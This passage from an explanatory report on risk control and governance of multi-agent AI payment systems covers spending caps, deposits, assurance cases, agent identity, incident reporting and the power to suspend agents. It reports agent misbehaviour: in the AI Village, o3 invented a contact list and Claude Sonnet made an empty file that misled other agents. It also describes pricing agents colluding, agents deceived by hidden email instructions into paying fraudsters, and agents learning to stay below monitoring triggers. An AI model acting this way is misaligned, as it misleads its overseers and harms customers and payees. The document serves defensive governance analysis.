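All these measures work better against a sudden theft than a slow one. A fraudster who sends one forged invoice for $24,000 each week stays far below the hourly cap, and the total passes $300,000 in the thirteenth week. The time to stop is then months, because nobody has noticed the theft. A $30,000 limit on total payments to any new account, until someone confirms the account by phone, would block the second invoice.

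Using reversible actions lets a company recover some of its losses. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer if the company reports it quickly, but a cryptocurrency payment usually can't be recovered unless the recipient agrees to return it. For some harms, neither caps nor reversal helps. An agent that leaks the budget does all the damage in one message, and nobody can take the information back.

### Who can change the cap?

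Drift had limits that should have slowed its attackers, but according to Hypernative, the attackers used the administrator's powers to raise the circuit breakers in five markets at once. If the payment company's administrator can raise the hourly cap, a thief with the administrator's password can too, and the $300,000 bound no longer holds.

Delaying increases can protect the cap itself, as a delay could have protected Drift's settings. Suppose any increase takes effect only after 24 hours, and the company can stop a theft within six hours. If a thief requests an increase at the start of the attack, the old cap still applies when the company shuts the program down. The bound therefore holds even if an administrator is compromised, but only if the administrator cannot also shorten the delay, silence the alarm or install another payment program.

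The cap has its own trusted computing base, which includes everyone and everything able to change or get around it. This base can be much smaller than the whole payment system's. A program that adds up amounts and reads a clock does not have to judge invoices, so engineers can prove it correct and a different organisation can run it. The company's bank is a natural choice.

The union bound applies here too. A sudden theft can exceed $300,000 only if the cap fails or the stop takes longer than six hours. Suppose the chance of a theft within the year is 0.2% with a failed cap and 0.3% with a late stop. Their sum, 0.5%, replaces the 2% from the first three rows of the table, so the total falls from 8% to 6.5%. The other 6% comes mostly from forged invoices. If phone calls and the limit on new accounts cut that 6% to 1.5%, the total becomes 2%.

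### Making conflicting votes expensive

After a theft, the company will want to know which agents were responsible. A protocol is accountable if, whenever its safety guarantee fails, the signed messages prove which members broke its rules. If the company has paid two versions of an invoice, the overlap between the two quorums gives it proof against at least two keys, or at least *f* + 1 keys in a group of 3*f* + 1 members.

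This proof comes after the money is gone, but a deposit can deter the offence beforehand. Each operator puts up money and forfeits it if someone presents such a proof. Ethereum's validators put up deposits like this, and the penalty for conflicting votes grows when many validators cast them at about the same time. Finalising two conflicting blocks would take two-thirds of the voting weight for each, so validators with at least one-third of the weight would have signed both and could lose their deposits.

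Let *D* be the deposit, *q* the chance that a guilty operator really loses it, and *G* the gain from the attack. Corrupt operators lose money on average if

(*f* + 1) × *D* × *q* > *G*

For the payment company, *f* is 1. With deposits of $100,000 each and a 90% chance of forfeiture, two corrupt operators can expect to lose $180,000. Under the hourly cap they might gain $300,000, so the attack is profitable. If the company halves the cap to $25,000 an hour, they can gain at most $150,000, and the attack is no longer profitable. A lower cap therefore reduces the deposits that a system needs.

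The comparison works only for attackers who would lose their own money. A thief who steals two keys pays only for the break-in, while the operators lose their deposits. Corrupting a quorum therefore costs only as much as the cheapest method, whether that is bribing operators, breaking into their machines or deceiving their staff. At Humanity Protocol, an attacker gained two quorums by infecting one developer's computer. Deposits would have given the owners a reason to guard their keys better, but would not have made the malware more expensive.

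An agent also loses its deposit only for misconduct that signatures can prove. If three agents collude to approve a forged invoice, they sign no conflicting messages. An agent that stays silent may be sabotaging the vote or may have lost its connection. Someone has to judge such cases from other evidence, under a contract or liability law.

Honest operators can lose their deposits too. An operator who restores a backup and accidentally runs the same key on two machines may produce the same evidence as a cheat. A shared bug could make many operators do this at once, and Ethereum's rising penalty would then be harshest for people who had only chosen a popular program. The payment company's suppliers would probably charge more to accept this risk.

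### Arguing that the rest is acceptable

An assurance case brings all this evidence together to support a decision. It is a written argument that a particular system meets a stated goal, with the goal divided into smaller claims and evidence given for each. The payment company might claim in its case that the chance of losing more than $300,000 in a year is at most 2%. It would support this with smaller claims about the cap, the time to stop and the checks on new accounts, using test results, the bank's contract and records of practice alarms as evidence.

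The main advantage is that a critic can see which claim lacks support. Many standards instead prescribe good engineering practices, with stricter ones for more dangerous systems. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that engineers who used one such standard, IEC 61508, disagreed about how reliable its practices make a system. They also complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

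But the people who write an assurance case usually want approval, and they may look harder for support than for objections. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work on its safety case. The payment company could reduce this problem by paying someone else to look for flaws in its argument, though the reviewer may still miss a hazard that everyone else has missed.

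Doubt about the argument itself can outweigh the number it produces. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its case is sound. If the case is sound, the chance of a serious loss is at most 2%, and if it is not, the company has no bound at all. The most it can then claim is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

This is very cautious, since a faulty argument does not make a loss certain. Still, by this calculation the company would have to be about 97% sure of its argument before it could claim a chance of loss below 5%. Littlewood and Strigini write that if they rewrote their 1993 paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on doubt about the argument itself.

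The company can also start with little at stake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. For example, the company could allow payments of up to $3,000 after 1,000 faultless payments, and up to $30,000 after 10,000. By the 3/*N* rule, the bound on the average loss per payment would be $9 at both stages. This works for accidental errors but not against a patient fraudster, who would send honest invoices until the limit rose.

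No calculation determines whether a 2% chance is acceptable. Reid and colleagues note that under the international risk standard ISO 31000, deciding this is a separate step from measuring the risk and depends on the organisation. When a system cannot meet a strict target, people can choose a less strict one. Littlewood and Strigini say they should do so openly, as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating the technical evidence to claim that the system meets the original target.

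At the payment company, for example, the finance director could sign a statement accepting a 2% chance of losing more than $300,000 within a year. The statement should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if a supplier changes its model or someone raises the cap. Otherwise it may stay in force after the system it describes has changed. It also binds only the people who sign it, and others who haven't agreed to the risk can still be harmed, such as a small contractor that cannot pay its staff because the company has halted all payments.

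Accepting a risk in writing at least leaves a record of who chose what. Kelp and LayerZero disagreed publicly over whether anyone had advised against using a single verifier. A dated statement signed by both companies before the theft would have settled the question.

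## Governing agents across organisations

After a company's finance director accepts a risk in writing, someone still has to check who runs each agent, stop any that misbehave, and pay for any damage. Governance means deciding who may do these things and who answers for the result. This is simplest when one company runs every agent, and harder when the agents belong to companies that cannot inspect or command one another.

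The Australian government commissioned a detailed study of this problem from Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and published it in August 2026 as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. It sorts systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept its rules.
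- In open environments, there is no common authority, and any shared rules are voluntary.

The tier does not depend on how capable the agents are. The same four payment agents could work in any of the three.

### From one company to a marketplace

One failure under singular governance occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Although people repeatedly told them there was no list, they searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, until a person ended the search.

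A label on each shared file, stating who created it and on what evidence, would have made the empty file easier to recognise. When one organisation governs every agent, it can require such labels without anyone else's agreement. It can also restore the files to an earlier state or remove an agent, as the Village eventually did with o3. The payment company has the same powers over its agents. If one of them records a delivery that never happened, the company can trace the entry, reverse it and stop all four agents.

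The payment company may leave this tier without noticing. Gradient Institute writes that an organisation enters the other tiers by choosing to operate there, but it also warns about customers and suppliers who start using their own agents. If a contractor hands its invoicing to an agent, the company's system then includes an agent that the company does not govern and did not choose to include.

If the company moves its purchasing to an online marketplace, where its agents make deals with contractors' agents, everyone has to accept the marketplace's rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both follow a shared framework.

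When a company's agents deal with agents from other organisations, the company can no longer read the other agents' instructions or reverse a deal by itself. In one of Gradient Institute's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A manager could have cancelled the order if both agents had belonged to one firm, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

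The buyer can prevent this by making its agent check the limit again just before it commits. The marketplace can also prevent it by giving every deal a cooling-off period that binds both sides. Only the marketplace can impose such a period, and the wait would also delay honest deals.

### On the open internet

If a company lets its agents find contractors anywhere on the internet, no marketplace checks the contractors or settles disputes. An agent might instead consult a reputation service, where other agents report how earlier deals went. Such a service is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one agent creates many identities and uses them to post praise for each other, so that outsiders think a contractor is popular and well reviewed.

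The control is to tie every identity to a verified owner, so that the service can discount praise from a single source. The payment company cannot do this alone, because the control depends on whoever issues the identities and runs the reputation service. Counting the agents that give praise is a poor substitute, because one person can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Some of those people may have run many agents openly, but at that average a dozen people could post a thousand favourable reviews, one from each agent.

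The company can limit its exposure in two ways. It can restrict its agents to narrow tasks, such as collecting quotes but not accepting them, though this gives up much of what makes agents useful. Or it can deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, and use shared services to verify this, but that works only with contractors who have adopted the standards.

| What the company may need to do | Within one firm | In a marketplace | On the open internet |
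|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect another agent | The company can | Only the agent's owner can, unless the rules require disclosure | Only the agent's owner can |
| Find out who owns it | The company has its own list | The marketplace keeps a register | Possible only if the owner has joined a voluntary scheme |
| Undo a deal | A manager cancels it | The marketplace settles the dispute | A court may help, if the company can find the owner |
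| Stop every agent involved | The company can | The marketplace can, on its own platform | Nobody can |

### Admission and identity

A protocol that tolerates one faulty agent out of four offers little protection if the same firm secretly owns three of them. Admission rules determine which agents may join a system, and identity checks establish who is behind them. These measures reduce the risk that one party poses as many, and they let other participants hold someone responsible. They do not make an identified agent less likely to make mistakes, such as misreading an invoice.

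NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. This matters especially for financial transactions, where neither side should be able to deny later what it agreed to. If an agent makes a payment using an employee's login, the payment will be recorded as the employee's. Gradient Institute recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart.

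Companies and marketplaces can do most of this with existing technology. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

The open internet has technical standards for such credentials, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free, automatic certificates, which helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Nobody has the funding or the standing to do the same for agents, and a commercial platform has little reason to issue identities to agents it does not control.

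Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because the issuer may not know who is relying on it. One answer is to make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts one hour instead of 30 days, a thief can use it for at most an hour, but an agent that runs all month must renew it about 720 times. If the issuer goes offline, the agent cannot renew its credential, which soon stops working.

### Records and incident reports

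After a disputed purchase, the buyer's records may show when it lowered the spending limit, and the seller's may show when its agent accepted the deal. An investigator needs both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a shared log in which each company signs the record of what its own agents did. The signature prevents the company from changing its account later without being detected.

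Such records do little to prevent the first loss, but they reduce the risk that a fault goes unnoticed or that the wrong company pays for it. They depend on shared identities, because an entry is of little use if nobody knows whose agent made it. They also depend on companies being willing to reveal prices and other business details to an auditor. Sometimes it is impossible to identify a culprit even with complete records, because the harm came from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive.

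An audit can also test the people who supervise agents. The auditor adds requests with known errors to the ones reviewers normally receive and counts how many errors they catch. At the payment company, this would show whether managers still read requests or only click "allow".

Incident reports reduce the risk from shared faults because other companies with the same weakness can learn from them. Suppose 40 companies use agents with the same flaw, and a fraudster robs one company a day. If the first victim's warning reaches the others after the third theft and they can fix the flaw at once, 37 companies lose nothing.

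Learning about incidents depends on victims reporting them. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database mostly collect failures that have already become public, and companies have a reason to keep other failures private to protect their reputations. According to Gradient Institute, the subtle failures that companies find internally would be the most useful for governance, but nobody collects them. A marketplace can require its members to report incidents to each other, but reporting is voluntary on the open internet.

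*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes advice on reporting. Its ten voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use such agents. The document also covers near-misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone suffers a loss.

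NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" narrowly, as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's rules or safeguards, such as an unauthorised payment. If an agent pays a fraudster because of instructions hidden in an email, they treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. It may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but a company that records the two kinds of incident separately could easily miss a case in which one agent was deceived and the next exceeded its authority.

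### Who can stop an agent?

The power to suspend an agent limits how long a failure lasts, and so how much damage it does. Within one company, the main difficulty is stopping everything the agent has started. An orchestrator may have launched other agents that keep running after it shuts down. Gradient Institute recommends sending the shutdown signal to all of them, and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal does not arrive.

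A marketplace can suspend agents that belong to other companies, which helps against harms that their owners have no reason to stop. For example, if several sellers' agents each learn that rivals match price cuts but also follow price rises, they may settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Older pricing software seems to have had a similar effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted it.

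The marketplace can look for prices that move together, but honest sellers also raise prices together when their costs go up. Suppose 50 of 10,000 agents collude, and an automatic detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would suspend 45 guilty agents and about 100 innocent ones. A short suspension followed by a human review would limit the damage to the innocent sellers, but would also let some colluders return.

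Suspension therefore depends on authority as well as good detection, and open environments lack that authority too. A harmful instruction may spread through several registries and marketplaces, and no single operator can halt it everywhere. Operators have no forum for coordinating a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have if the halt cost other people money.

### Who pays?

The threat of dismissal or legal action can deter a clerk from dishonesty, but it does not deter an AI agent. Liability therefore has to fall on a person or organisation, which then has a reason to choose safer agents and supervise them. Gradient Institute recommends assigning this responsibility to named roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive mistake afterwards.

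Marketplace rules can set out by contract who bears a loss. They might specify, for example, that a seller may rely on whatever spending limit the buyer's agent presents when it signs. If the agent bought a server using an outdated limit, the buyer would then bear the cost, and the buyer is best placed to fix the problem. The rules can also name an arbitrator and set the standard of evidence.

Contracts work less well when the victims are not parties to them. When agents collude to raise prices, the companies that run them benefit and customers pay more, so no member of the marketplace may want to complain. On the open internet, a victim may not even be able to find the agent's owner. Liability depends on knowing who the owner is, having records of what the agent did, and the owner having enough money to pay.

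Insurance can cover losses that an owner could not pay alone, which reduces the risk that one theft ruins a company. It reduces the total loss only if the insurer also demands better safeguards. Insurers have difficulty setting prices because they need data on past losses, and incident reports are scarce.

Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance of losing $300,000 in a year. It can expect about 20 claims a year, or $6 million, and if the losses are independent, more than 35 claims would be very unlikely. Suppose instead that a tenth of each company's risk comes from one flaw in a model they all use. The average is still $6 million, but in about one year in 500 all the companies claim at once, for $300 million. The insurer then has to hold far more money in reserve or exclude shared failures from the policy,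 which are the failures that a company's extra agents protect against least.

### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, NIST is working with industry to develop standards for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published by NIST in February 2026, sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative directly addresses interaction between agents, since one of its aims is for them to work together across different systems.

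NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month, focuses on agents inside an enterprise. Its questions cover how companies might identify these agents and how existing standards need to change. NIST returned to identity in two blog posts, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agent systems and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. These publications are groundwork for standards, and a marketplace cannot yet require its members to comply with them.

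The joint advice on incidents mostly concerns what one organisation does with its own agents. It recommends that those agents communicate with each other only through intended channels so that they cannot coordinate without permission.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Gradient Institute cites the framework for several controls. One, which can be applied to a single agent, is to include agents in a company's existing system for managing identities and access. Two others concern interaction and involve tagging data with its origin as it passes between agents and mapping which data crosses from one organisation to another.

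The EU's AI Act places its high-risk duties on the companies that provide or use an individual AI system. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties probably wouldn't apply to the payment agents anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not paying invoices.

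Britain's plan is the newest and least developed. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. These subjects apply to AI in general, but disclosure could help with interaction between agents if governments ask for reports on failures that involve several companies.

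None of these measures gives anyone the authority to issue and revoke agents' identities on the open internet, or to halt a failure that spreads across platforms. Gradient Institute says companies cannot close either gap by themselves. It makes no policy recommendations and leaves the question of new laws to regulators and legal scholars.

### Should protocol operators stay neutral?

A protocol's operator can leave every security setting to its users or refuse to serve those whose settings are too weak. LayerZero left the settings to its users before the KelpDAO theft, then moved towards refusing weak ones.

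One argument for neutrality is that the operator cannot easily tell a bridge that holds a billion dollars from a test system that holds nothing, so a single minimum safety setting may be too weak for the bridge and too strict for the test system. Users may also treat the minimum as a recommendation and stop thinking about what they need. An operator that can reject unsafe settings can also reject customers for other reasons. Direct competitors support A2A, and they might not if one of them could use the standard to shut out another.

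Supporters of enforced minimums can reply that the person who chooses a setting often does not bear the loss. The owner of a bridge decides how many verifiers it needs, but the money in its reserve belongs to its users. Companies can also lose business by being cautious. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of agents that share a limited resource, such as water in a reservoir. A company that restrains its own agents loses out to companies that do not, so the rules have to bind everyone. Monitoring for collusion also has to be mandatory, since companies that profit from high prices have no reason to install it voluntarily.

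The case for minimum safeguards is strong where mistakes hurt outsiders and weaker where a company risks only its own money. Even in the strong case, the protocol need not set the minimum. A marketplace or an insurer can turn away companies with weak settings, while the protocol remains open to experiments. A careless company could still go elsewhere, but its customers would have some warning.

Even MCP's official software development kit broke the specification's rule on sanitising tool output. A written minimum standard therefore also needs tests, and someone with the authority to exclude products that fail them.

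### The power to admit and halt

Anyone who can admit, suspend and replace agents can also take over a vote. Suppose the marketplace is allowed to replace payment agents it has suspended. If it suspends three of the four and replaces them with agents it controls, it can get any invoice paid. The controls that protect the company from its contractors therefore expose it to the marketplace, and to anyone who steals the marketplace administrator's password.

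The operator may also have its own reasons to misuse its power to suspend agents. A marketplace operator that also sells goods can suspend a competitor's agent during the busiest week of the year and claim the suspension is a precaution. Gradient Institute treats a platform that introduces its own agents as an ordinary participant. That is reasonable for a study that sets market failures aside, but the platform, unlike other participants, can suspend its rivals.

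Publishing a marketplace's suspension rules would help an innocent seller challenge a suspension. However, Gradient Institute recommends hiding the exact conditions that trigger automatic limits on shared resources, because agents could learn to stay just short of them. If a marketplace hides its suspension triggers in the same way, the seller cannot check whether the marketplace applied the rule fairly. An independent reviewer could see the triggers without publishing them, but everyone would have to trust the reviewer.

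A single issuer of identities creates a similar dependence. If it goes offline, agents with short-lived credentials stop working everywhere. An attacker who steals its signing key can admit any number of false agents. Several competing issuers would reduce this risk, but the most careless could let in agents that the others had refused. Incompatible systems could also lock companies into one supplier.

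Dividing the powers makes each less dangerous. The marketplace could let one employee suspend an agent for a few hours, require several people to extend the suspension, and leave the choice of a replacement to the agent's owner. An attacker with one stolen password could then interrupt payments for an afternoon but could not fill the vote with their own agents. The company would still have to accept the interruption, and a contractor who needed the money that day would have to wait for it.
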